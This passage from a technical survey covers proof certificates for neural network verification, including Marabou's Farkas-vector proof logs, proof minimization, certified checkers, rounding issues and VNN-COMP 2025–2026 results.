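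*Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) credits the main ideas and the core of its lower bound to GPT-5.6-Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 generated a Lean proof of the paper's main theorems.

These results do not change the comparison between network certificates, because the verifiers described so far do not use parity reasoning. The resolution result adds another hard family to the second row of the table.

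The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a larger effect, because the claim that listing all linear regions is essentially the fastest way to verify a network depends on that hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that new algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic count the solutions of a formula with n variables and clauses of fixed length in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out.

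Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is that no algorithm decides formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. Many lower bounds still hold under it, with a slightly smaller exponent. Their list of examples does not include neural network verification, so the claim about linear regions now needs a new argument.

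The new algorithms will not speed up verifiers. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) works out the constants in OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an advantage over trying all assignments only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. The lower bounds on proof length in this section still hold, because they do not depend on any unproved hypothesis.

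### Short proofs can be hard to find

A short certificate is useful only if a verifier can find it. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds a proof of every true claim in time polynomial in the lengths of the claim and its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) builds on this result.

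Their argument converts a formula F into a second formula, which encodes the claim that F has a short resolution refutation. If F is satisfiable, the second formula is unsatisfiable, and resolution can refute it in polynomially many steps. The refutation follows a satisfying assignment of F through the supposed proof and shows that every line is true under it, including the last, which should be the empty clause and so cannot be true. If F is unsatisfiable, any resolution refutation of the second formula must be exponentially long. An algorithm that automates resolution would find the short refutation in the first case and fail to find one in the second, so it would decide whether F is satisfiable.

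The translation into networks preserves the lengths of these proofs up to a polynomial factor. So unless P = NP, no verifier can always find learned-clause certificates about phases in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, even for networks with one hidden layer. Automating cutting planes, a stronger proof system, is also NP-hard, and Fleming and colleagues extend this result to stabbing planes with coefficients of at most quasi-polynomial size.

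Trees are easier to search for. Beame and Pitassi gave an algorithm for tree-like resolution that also works for phase trees. Suppose a network has k unstable neurons and some tree with S leaves proves the query. One of the two subtrees below the root has at most S/2 leaves. The algorithm tries all 2k choices of a neuron and a phase, and searches each resulting case for a tree with at most S/2 leaves. When it finds one, it keeps that split and continues with the opposite case, which still has a tree with at most S leaves. The running time is about k^O(log S), which is quasi-polynomial if S is polynomial.

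For k = 1,000 and S = 1,000, the leading term (2k)^(log S) is about 10^33, so practical verifiers rely on splitting rules instead. A much faster algorithm may not exist. A work cited in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) proves that the exponent log n is essentially optimal for tree-like resolution, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A slightly weaker version may hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, since the framework of Brunner and colleagues covers many such reductions.

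Individual cuts can also be hard to find. Comb inequalities are a classical family of cuts for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. *Separating comb inequalities is NP-hard* (2026) proves that a program can check in polynomial time whether a given comb excludes a given fractional solution, but that deciding whether such a comb exists is NP-complete.

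A stronger proof system can have shorter proofs and still be slower to use. Pseudo-Boolean solvers, which reason with integer inequalities, handle pigeonhole problems very well. But in 2017 Beame and colleagues reported that even the best of them outperformed clause-learning SAT solvers only in very limited cases, because deriving and handling inequalities takes more work. Integer programming solvers also split mostly on single variables, although general splits can give much smaller trees. Gläser and Pfetsch explain that single variables are easier to choose, keep the constraints short and often allow the solver to fix further variables.

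## Proof logs that an independent program can check

The lower bounds in the last section apply to the shortest possible certificate. The proof logs that verifiers write during a search can be much longer, because they include facts that turn out to be useless. Their length also depends on how much detail the verifier leaves for the checker to reconstruct.

### Marabou's proof tree

Marabou, the arithmetic solver in PICID, has been able to write proofs since 2022, when Isac and colleagues added the feature. They knew of no other neural network verifier that had it at the time. The certificate is a tree of splits with a contradiction at each leaf, like the three-leaf example in the first section.

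Between splits, Marabou tightens the bounds of its variables, often thousands of times in one run. Storing a proof for every bound would take far too much memory, and many of these bounds play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps only two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. Both refer directly to the bounds that hold at the current node of the tree, so Marabou can discard the intermediate steps.

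In the three-leaf example, the case where both neurons are active shows how these vectors arise. Equation 1 is x_1 − x_2 − b_1 = 0, equation 2 is −b_2 − 2f_1 = 0, and equation 4 is b_1 − f_1 = 0. The input x_1 is at least 2, and x_2 is at most 1.

- Equation 1 gives b_1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1, with the vector [1, 0, 0, 0, 0].
- Equation 4 turns this into f_1 ≥ 1. Marabou adds equation 4 to the vector, which becomes [1, 0, 0, 1, 0].
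- Equation 2 turns this into b_2 ≤ −2. Marabou multiplies the vector by −2 and adds equation 2, which gives [−2, 1, 0, −2, 0].

The active phase requires b_2 ≥ 0, so the case is impossible, and [−2, 1, 0, −2, 0] is the Farkas vector in the leaf. In general, suppose an equation expresses a variable x as a sum of terms c_j x_j. To justify a new upper bound on x, Marabou multiplies each c_j by the vector for x_j's upper bound if c_j is positive, or for its lower bound if c_j is negative. It then adds these products to the vector that produces the equation. With n variables and m equations, this takes 2n vectors of m entries each, however often the bounds change.

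A split imposes new bounds that need no justification within their case, so Marabou resets the vectors for those bounds to zero. The other vectors stay valid in both cases because a split only tightens bounds.

Farkas vectors cannot express the bounds that follow from a ReLU, f = ReLU(b), so Marabou logs each of these as a lemma. The lemma contains the new bound, the name of the rule and a Farkas vector that proves the old bound. The 2022 version has five rules:

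- If f ≥ c for a positive number c, then b ≥ c.
- If b ≥ c for a positive number c, then f ≥ c.
- If f ≤ c, then b ≤ c.
- If b ≤ c for a positive number c, then f ≤ c.
- If b ≤ 0, then f ≤ 0.

Later vectors at the same node and below it can use the new bound as if it were part of the query. Each lemma adds a vector to the log, whereas a linear tightening only overwrites an existing one.

The checker must verify the vector and the rule of each lemma, as well as the splits and the leaves. It never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

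### The first test on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues ran the new version on 180 ACAS Xu queries, from 45 networks with four properties each. Marabou reported 113 of them safe. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 12,900 per safe query. Logging added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. The 5.7% does not include the time lost by switching off several bound-tightening methods that Marabou could not yet log.

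The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. All leaves passed in 97 of the 113 queries, and most of the others had only a few failures. One query had many, perhaps because its equations contain very small coefficients.

The checker can reject a leaf even when the verifier's answer was right, because the case may be impossible for a reason that the stored vector does not prove. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 cases to the SMT solver cvc5, which proved each of them impossible in under 20 seconds. In the later comparison with PICID, cvc5 could not solve any complete ACAS Xu query in two hours. A fast verifier can therefore handle most cases in floating-point arithmetic and leave a few difficult ones to a slower but more reliable solver.

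### Lemmas the proof does not need

Marabou logs each lemma when it derives it, before it is clear whether the final proof will use it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to remove the lemmas that the proof doesn't need. Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the method traces the bounds used in the contradiction back to their origin, much as PICID does. If a bound came from a lemma, the method marks that lemma as needed and repeats the analysis on the lemma's own vector. Lemmas are numbered in the order they are derived, and each can depend only on earlier ones, so the analysis cannot loop. Once Marabou has finished the subtree below a node, it can delete every unmarked lemma at that node.

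A second procedure also removes some of the marked lemmas. The largest value of a combined equation is often far below zero, so the contradiction still holds if a few bounds are looser. For each lemma, the procedure computes how much this value would rise if the checker used the variable's original bound instead. It then removes lemmas in order of this amount, smallest first, as long as the value stays negative. This greedy order removes as many lemmas as possible from a single vector, but it does not guarantee the shortest proof, since keeping one lemma may require keeping a long chain of others.

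The three-neuron network from the section on PICID illustrates both procedures. Marabou can derive the lemmas f_2 ≤ 0 and b_3 ≤ 0 without any split, and then close the query with the combined equation

−f_1 + b_3 − 2f_2 − 4f_3 + 2y = 0

whose left side is at most −2. The variable f_2 has a negative coefficient, so the calculation uses its lower bound and never its upper bound. The lemma f_2 ≤ 0 is therefore unnecessary. The lemma b_3 ≤ 0 does affect the calculation, but with the original bound b_3 ≤ 1 the left side is still at most −1. Both lemmas can go, and the log shrinks from three vectors to one.

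The printed algorithm has a small error. It allows removals until the value reaches exactly zero. That is enough to prove a lemma's bound, but closing a leaf requires the value to stay below zero.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. The table shows the average number of vectors per proof, counting leaves and lemmas, for safe queries that every version solved. Cora contains image classifiers trained on MNIST, and MaxLeaky is a wine classifier that uses three activation functions.

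| Benchmark | Original log | After dependency analysis | After greedy removal as well | Checking time in seconds, original → both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 66.37 → 7.78 |
| Cersyve | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | 13.77 → 2.62 |
| Cora | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 1,633.47 → 266.17 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | 2.67 → 1.89 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
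| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 5.89 → 0.96 |

The proof must keep all its leaves, so the removed vectors all belonged to lemmas. On ACAS Xu, more than four fifths of the log was lemmas the proof did not need. The long and short logs prove the same claim with the same format and tree, so the extra size comes from the solver's bookkeeping, not the proof system. Even the short log may be far from the minimum, because the method does not change the splits or the Farkas vectors it keeps. Isac and colleagues suggest looking for vectors that depend on fewer lemmas.

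The savings are also large in bytes. Marabou's newer encoding has two equations for each hidden neuron and one for each output, or 605 for an ACAS Xu network. A full vector has one entry per equation, so at eight bytes per entry, 302,021 vectors take about 1.5 gigabytes and 52,890 take about 0.26 gigabytes. Storing only the nonzero entries would make both logs smaller.

With a limit of 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Dependency analysis alone reduced this number to 0, but 29 queries ran out of time. With greedy removal as well, 11 ran out of memory and 21 ran out of time. The number of solved queries, safe or unsafe, rose from 123 to 151 with dependency analysis and to 148 with both steps. Greedy removal makes proofs shorter but doesn't always help the verifier finish.

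On Cora, checking the original proofs took an average of 1,633 seconds, compared with 1,278 seconds to find them. After both steps, checking took 266 seconds, but verification took 24% longer. On the other benchmarks, the effect on verification time ranged from a 2% decrease to an 11% increase.

### Storing only the splits

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) presents a format with much less detail, the activation pattern tree proof. The file lists the leaves of the splitting tree, each as a set of neuron phases, and contains no Farkas vectors, lemmas or network weights. A small example has four hidden neurons and these four leaves:

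- neuron 4 inactive
- neuron 4 active, neuron 2 inactive
- neurons 4, 2 and 1 active
- neurons 4 and 2 active, neuron 1 inactive

The leaf with neuron 4 inactive covers 8 of the 16 combinations of phases. The list repeats each split in every leaf below it, so it can be much longer than the tree. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 splits, but if every split closes one case and continues in the other, the list names about 500,000 phases. However, the checker can process the leaves in parallel without first reconstructing the tree.

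For each leaf, the checker sets up a mixed integer program with a 0/1 variable for every neuron whose phase is still open, then uses the commercial solver Gurobi to show that the program has no solution. A verifier that splits on phases needs little change to write these files, and the paper adapted both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT's best configuration produced trees with 95 leaves on average (median 36), and α,β-CROWN's produced 230 (median 180). The files leave out most of the proof, so these counts are not directly comparable with Marabou's much larger ones. The mixed integer programs averaged 601 unstable neurons for NeuralSAT's proofs and 414 for α,β-CROWN's.

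Because the checker can use any method that Gurobi offers, including cuts, the number of leaves is a poor measure of a query's difficulty. For the paired network, the lower bound of 2^n cells does not apply, and a single leaf with no splits is a valid certificate.

The checker also shortens the trees it receives. After it closes a leaf, it tries to close the parent node, without the last split. If the parent's program has no solution either, the checker can skip the other branch and move up another level. A second optimisation computes tighter bounds to fix as many phases as possible before checking starts. Without these optimisations, the largest trees had more than 10,000 leaves, but with them the checker never processed more than 1,000. Many of the logged splits were therefore needed only because the verifier's bounds were weaker. The number of certified queries rose by 5% with branch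 skipping, 36% with phase fixing, and 46% with both.

The main test used 400 safe robustness queries on 16 networks with between 64 and 3,920 neurons. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 of them within 1,000 seconds, including solving and checking. Marabou and its checker completed 70, only one of which involved a convolutional network. Much of this difference probably comes from the verifiers rather than from using short logs instead of detailed ones. NeuralSAT is faster than Marabou on large networks, and the test left out the ACAS Xu networks, which have few inputs. The share of finished proofs that the checker could confirm is a better measure of the format, and it was between 93.7% and 99.4% for four configurations of the two verifiers.

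The new checker has only 800 lines of Python, compared with about 20,000 lines for each of the two verifiers. But its answer also depends on the solver Gurobi, which is far larger and uses floating-point arithmetic. The paper reports a test of the checker's code by symbolic execution, a technique that explores many paths through a program at once. The test covered a version of about 100 lines, assumed that the solver was correct, and reached its time limit before exploring every path.

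### Certifying a smaller network

A verifier can try to prove the property for a simpler network instead of logging less about each case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a certificate with two independent parts. One part proves the property for a smaller, abstract network. The other proves that the abstract network's possible outputs include every output of the original on the input region, so the property also holds for the original.

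The abstraction comes from CORA, a toolbox that computes sets of possible outputs. CORA removes neurons in the same layer that have similar output ranges and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. In one example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their weights in the output are 1, 1 and −5, so their total contribution lies between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstract network drops all three neurons and adds an unknown number p from this interval to the output. Marabou can treat p as an extra input, so its usual proof trees work for the abstract network.

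The proof of the abstraction can be short because it needs to list only the removed neurons in each layer. The checker can recompute the intervals and compare the remaining weights with the original ones. The tree for the abstract network may also be much smaller, because each removed unstable neuron halves the number of phase combinations. But the intervals make the network's behaviour less precise, which can require additional splits or make the abstract network unsafe when the original is safe. In the latter case, the procedure adds detail back and tries again. It writes a proof only after finding a safe abstract network, so failed attempts add nothing to the log.

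This method cannot remove any neuron from the paired network, because each removal allows a value that already counts as a violation. If an interval [0, 1] replaces b_1, the first term becomes x_1 − a_1 + p, which reaches 1 for any x_1 between 0 and 1. If the interval replaces a_1, the term becomes x_1 + b_1 − p, which reaches 1 at x_1 = 1 and p = 0. Removing the neuron that carries x_1 to the output allows a value of 2. The method suits networks in which many neurons hardly vary over the input region. Elboher and colleagues present it as work in progress and give no measurements, so how much it shortens proofs in practice is unknown.

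### Binarized networks

For some networks, a verifier can use proof formats that already exist for Boolean formulas. In a binarized neural network, every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is 1 or −1. A neuron's output is true exactly when at least k of its input literals are true, for some fixed k. The whole query becomes a Boolean formula that is unsatisfiable exactly when the query is safe.

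Translating each neuron into clauses for an ordinary SAT solver makes the formula very large. A neuron with n inputs adds on the order of n new variables and clauses, and even a network with a few hundred neurons can produce millions. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues instead extended a SAT solver and its proof format to handle neurons directly. A new kind of proof step derives a clause from a neuron in one line. Suppose that x_4 is true exactly when at least two of the literals x_1, "not x_2" and x_3 are true. If the proof has already shown that x_4 is false, at most one of the three literals can be true. The clause "not x_1 or not x_3" follows in one step, and the checker confirms it by counting.

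Yang and colleagues compared three combinations of solver and checker on 125 safe robustness queries, with a limit of 500 seconds.

| Reasoning | Solver | Queries solved | Proofs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses only | CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Integer inequalities | RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Clauses with steps for neurons | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

The new solver and checker were 9 times faster than CaDiCaL and its checker, and 18 times faster than RoundingSat and its checker, on queries that both pairs in each comparison completed. RoundingSat solved almost as many queries as the new solver, but its checker ran out of time on nearly half of its proofs. The new step probably shortens proofs by only a polynomial factor, because ordinary clauses can also express the counting with extra variables, but in practice this factor determines whether the checker finishes.

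The extra variables are an even bigger problem when counting the inputs that violate a property. An approximate counter adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of the solutions. After m constraints leave a small number s of solutions, it estimates the total as s · 2^m. The certificate lists these solutions, and a proof of unsatisfiability shows there are no others. With the clause translation, each listed solution must also give a value to every extra variable, which makes the files very large. The older method completed and certified 41 of 960 counts, while the version with direct support for neurons certified 827.

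The certificates also exposed a bug in the solver. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the neuron's constraint in terms of the opposite literals, but it had failed to update the list of literals that it watches for changes, so it drew wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues found the error only when they ran benchmarks through the certification process, and they say ordinary testing would hardly have caught it.

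### Checkers with a correctness proof

A checker can itself contain bugs. Yang and colleagues have a formal proof that their checker for safe queries is correct, and the proof covers the machine code that runs. Marabou's original checker, written in C++, has no such proof and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them in the same language. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query at its root has no solution.

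The proof works by induction on the tree. At a leaf, a Farkas vector whose combined value is negative rules out every solution, which is the easy half of Farkas' lemma. The harder half, that every contradictory set of linear constraints has such a vector, isn't needed because the checker only has to reject false proofs, not find true ones. Desmartin and colleagues show that, at an inner node, any solution of the query also satisfies one of the two cases.

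The new checker was tested on 276 collision-avoidance queries, using a network with 137 ReLU neurons, and on 180 robot-navigation queries, using a network with 32. It and the checker it was compared with both accepted every proof, but they ran at very different speeds.

| Benchmark | Marabou finds the proof | Original checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
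| Robot navigation | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues describe the slowdown as a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, but this compares checking time with the time Marabou takes to find the proof. The Imandra checker is about 8,000 times slower than the original checker on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second. Exact arithmetic explains part of this difference. Another part probably comes from storing vectors as linked lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to access.

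For the test, Desmartin and colleagues also switched off the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLU constraints, which make up the largest part of a typical proof, and kept only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes. By the estimate above, an average ACAS Xu proof would be about 50 times this limit even after minimisation. Removing unnecessary lemmas is therefore important for reliability as well as size, because a slow but trustworthy checker can handle only short proofs.

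### Rounding errors in the certificate

Exact arithmetic in the checker does not require exact arithmetic in the verifier. Any list of multipliers turns true equations into another true equation, so a rounding error in a Farkas vector cannot make a false claim look true. It can only weaken the contradiction. Suppose that rounding changes the vector [−2, 1, 0, −2, 0] from the earlier example to [−2.001, 1, 0, −2, 0]. The combined equation is then

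−2.001x_1 + 2.001x_2 + 0.001b_1 − b_2 = 0

The variable b_1 no longer cancels, but it is at most 4 on the input region. The left side is therefore at most −4.002 + 2.001 + 0.004 − 0 = −1.997, so the contradiction still holds. The textbook version of Farkas' lemma requires all variables to cancel exactly, so the same error would make the certificate invalid.

The exact calculation is fairly simple. Every floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2. Sums and products of such numbers have the same form, and the checker never divides, so it does not need general fractions. It only has to keep more digits than a processor normally does. If the checker rounds its results, it may accept a certificate that proves nothing, because the vector's true largest value is zero or slightly above.

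### The checked query and the deployed network

A correct checker proves only that the query at the root of the tree has no solution, and that query may differ from the user's original query. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts logging, and the 2022 version does not record these changes. If the simplification introduces an error, the proof could pass the check even though the original query has a solution.

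The two-neuron example shows how this could happen. Its output is 0 on every input, so the query "is the output between 0 and 0.5?" has a solution. Suppose a faulty simplification adds the false bound b_1 ≤ 0.5, which contradicts equation 1 and closes the query without any split. The checker would accept this proof unless it compared the bounds at the root with the original query. In the Imandra test, Marabou settled some queries during simplification and produced no proof for them.

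The network in the query can also differ from the one in use. Verifiers treat a network as an exact function of real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. The result can depend on the order of additions, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on different machines. Isac and colleagues note that their proofs also assume an ideal network, and they call modelling a particular implementation an open challenge.

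A safety margin can close this gap if one can bound the rounding error. If the deployed output never differs from the ideal one by more than ε on the input region, then certifying that the ideal output stays below 1/2 − ε is enough to show that the deployed output stays below 1/2. The paired network allows any ε below 1/2, because the cuts prove that its ideal output is at most 0. An image classifier whose two highest scores are almost equal may have no such margin. The bound on the rounding error also needs a separate proof. Binarized networks avoid rounding error because each neuron only counts how many of its inputs have the right value, which a computer can do exactly.

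## What verification competitions and stress tests show

Few verifiers write proof logs, so most evidence about what they can prove comes from competitions and benchmark studies. These record answers and running times but no certificates, so they show which methods find a proof within a time limit but give much less information about its length.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules, which changed little in 2026. An instance consists of a network in ONNX format, a VNN-LIB file that describes the violation, and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Each team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores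 or a smaller one with a graphics processor (GPU). Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits should add up to at most six hours. Individual limits are therefore often short, for example 20 seconds for the text classifiers of SafeNLP and 100 seconds for a set of vision transformers.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero, with no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for, and the extended track contains the rest.

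The organisers usually do not know the correct answer. Troxell and colleagues write that a majority vote settles disagreements, but the rules require a tool that reports a violation to supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool that reports safety need not supply anything, so a false report of safety goes unnoticed unless a competitor finds a violation.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

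Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers scored the other seven teams' tools twice. Under the strict check, a violating input counts only if the property fails when the organisers rerun the network on it. The tolerant check also accepts inputs that miss a violation by at most 10^−6, because rounding can differ between machines.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools from eleven teams. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on July 24, 2026. The table groups the tools by the main kind of evidence their methods would yield. The grouping is rough because most tools combine several methods.

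| Evidence | Tool | 2025 score, strict / tolerant | 2026 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds from one pass | SuperSimple | – | 9 |
| Cover of the region, with bounds for each piece | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 / 1,600.0 | 1 |
| | Vibecheck | – | 2 |
| | PyRAT | 1,228.4 / 1,218.5 | 3 |
| | Bright | – | 7 |
| | ACT | – | 10 |
| | Agate | – | 13 |
| Learned clauses about phases | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 / 1,360.1 | 4 |
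| Reachable sets | NNV | 796.4 / 697.3 | 5 |
| | CORA | 987.2 / 954.6 | 6 |
| | n2v | – | 8 |
| | nnenum | 740.3 / 740.8 | 11 |
| None | SobolBox | 593.3 / 529.0 | 12 |

Branch-and-bound on GPUs leads the competition results. With the tolerant check, α,β-CROWN, which uses this method, scored the maximum of 1,600 points in 2025, so no tool beat it on any of the 16 regular benchmarks. It proved 1,493 instances safe, compared with 1,370 for NeuralSAT and 1,072 for PyRAT. Its lead was especially large on nn4sys, where it proved all 194 instances safe, compared with 120 for NeuralSAT and 40 for PyRAT. It was the only tool to score on two of the nine extended benchmarks, lsnc-relu and traffic sign recognition.

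On some benchmarks, other methods did as well as α,β-CROWN or slightly better. NeuralSAT and nnenum also solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, and in a benchmark about camera movements, PyRAT proved the safety of one instance that α,β-CROWN had left unresolved.

The SAT ReLU benchmark translates random Boolean formulas into networks with one hidden layer. The translation is similar to the one used to transfer lower bounds from proof complexity to networks. Half of the 100 formulas are unsatisfiable. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA proved all 50 of the corresponding networks safe, while PyRAT and nnenum proved only 9. The exponential lower bounds had little effect on the three leading tools because the formulas have at most 100 variables. α,β-CROWN can also pass small networks to an integer programming solver, so it may not have used a phase tree for these proofs.

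The tables from Kaulen and colleagues give an upper limit, though not an exact count, for the safe instances that no tool proved in the regular track. α,β-CROWN left 124 of 2,699 instances open: 71 on CIFAR-100, 27 on the CORA benchmark, 25 on Tiny ImageNet, and the one that PyRAT proved. So at most 123 safe instances went unproved, and probably fewer, since some of the 123 may be unsafe or solved by another tool. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN left 143 of 749 instances open, including 75 about vision transformers. Many of those 75 are probably safe, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack finds a violation.

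The 2026 competition was larger, with 3,373 instances in 24 regular benchmarks and 245 in six extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, came ninth of thirteen. It searches for a violation by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. Its rank suggests that many competition instances have a one-pass certificate or an easy violation. But the rank may also reflect that SuperSimple ran on every benchmark, while nnenum and ACT entered only some and a bug invalidated Agate's counterexamples.

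### Points for unproved claims

SobolBox samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report safety, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". On SafeNLP in 2025, it reported that 816 of the 1,080 instances were safe. α,β-CROWN had found violations for 647 instances, so at most 433 were safe. The strict check still credited SobolBox with 795 correct proofs, because most of the violations that contradicted it were within the rounding tolerance. The tolerant check counted 403 of its answers as wrong.

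NNV has a similar problem. For large networks it can use conformal prediction, a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. It reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances safe, including all 71 that α,β-CROWN had left undecided and 19 for which α,β-CROWN had found a violation, again within the tolerance. NNV scored highest on this benchmark under the strict check and zero under the tolerant one.

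The 2026 rules now require a violating input to lie exactly within the input region. A tool can still earn points if the output misses a violation by up to 10^−4, but only an exact violation counts against a tool that reported safety. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input region would change the query, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a violation in the enlarged region. A certificate checked in exact arithmetic would remove part of this ambiguity, because any remaining violation would have to come from rounding.

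### Whether verifiers complement each other

A ranking does not show whether lower-placed tools solve the same instances as the winner. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, studied this by testing eight complete verifiers, five that run on CPUs and three that use GPUs, on 79 image classifiers with 100 images each. His main analysis allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.012. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

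Of 2,500 instances from MNIST networks with ReLU neurons, 2,180 were proved safe by at least one of the three GPU tools, but only 895 by all three. For CIFAR-10, the numbers were 102 and 0. One weak tool is enough to make the number proved by all three small, so König also used two better measures. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves. Its Shapley value is the number of instances it adds when the tools join a group one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. He concluded that the best verifiers strongly complement each other, and found the same in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other missed.

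The activation function also affected the results. For MNIST networks with tanh neurons, the CPU-based VeriNet proved 527 of 600 instances safe, while the two suitable GPU tools together proved 291. For CIFAR-10 networks with tanh neurons, VeriNet solved no instances, while the GPU tools solved 497, nearly all by finding violations.

König published these results in October 2025 but chose the tools partly by their 2021 and 2022 rankings. Of those tools, only α,β-CROWN and nnenum also appear in the 2025 competition results. On that year's regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances, and all the other tools together could have added at most 124, or less than 5%. The tools therefore seem to complement each other less than they did, at least on benchmarks for which developers can tune their tools in advance. Combining tools may help more under default settings, which König used, as an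 ordinary user would. If so, a checker that accepts several certificate formats could confirm more queries than one restricted to a single format.

### Instances that are safe by construction

Troxell and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown answers by building networks that are safe by design. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine constructions with adjustable difficulty. They ran five verifiers on 225 instances using a 32-core server, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved safe. A dash means the verifier could not process the network.

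| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs of neurons | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Region based on the exact safe radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Convex function, largest at a corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired convolution channels | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant output on the region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
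| Contracting convolution layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial activations | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

No tool was best on every test. NeuralSAT and nnenum did better than α,β-CROWN when the region nearly reached the exact safe radius, the distance at which the first violation occurs. On oval21, one of two older competition benchmarks that Troxell and colleagues also tested, Marabou solved 20 of 30 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 15. The hardware probably contributed, since α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs.

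A network can be safe by construction and still lack a short proof. A few lines of algebra prove safety for the contracting layers. The exact radius requires an integer programming solver to search for the nearest violation. The corner construction evaluates a function at every corner of a box, and the number of corners doubles with each input that matters. For the polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for a violation from 50 random starting points and kept the instances where they found none. These 22 labels are therefore well supported but not proved.

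### Coupled neurons

Two of the constructions resemble the paired network. In the first, each pair has inputs

z_1 = w · x + b_1 and z_2 = −w · x + b_2, with b_1 + b_2 = 2γ > 0

The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger of ReLU(z_1) and ReLU(z_2), called r, is at least γ. The score of the correct class is the smallest r among all P pairs, and every other class scores 0. Troxell and colleagues note that a relaxation that treats the neurons independently may set both outputs of a pair to 0, which would be a violation.

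The triangle relaxation rules this out. The network computes r as ReLU(z_2) + ReLU(ReLU(z_1) − ReLU(z_2)), and the lower sides of the triangles imply r ≥ z_1 and r ≥ z_2. Averaging these two bounds gives r ≥ γ. Only the minimum over the pairs still needs splits. The network computes the minimum of s and r as s − ReLU(s − r), so splitting on this neuron makes the output either r or s. A tree that starts with the last comparison proves the property with P leaves, just as a tree with d leaves handles the maximum of d inputs.

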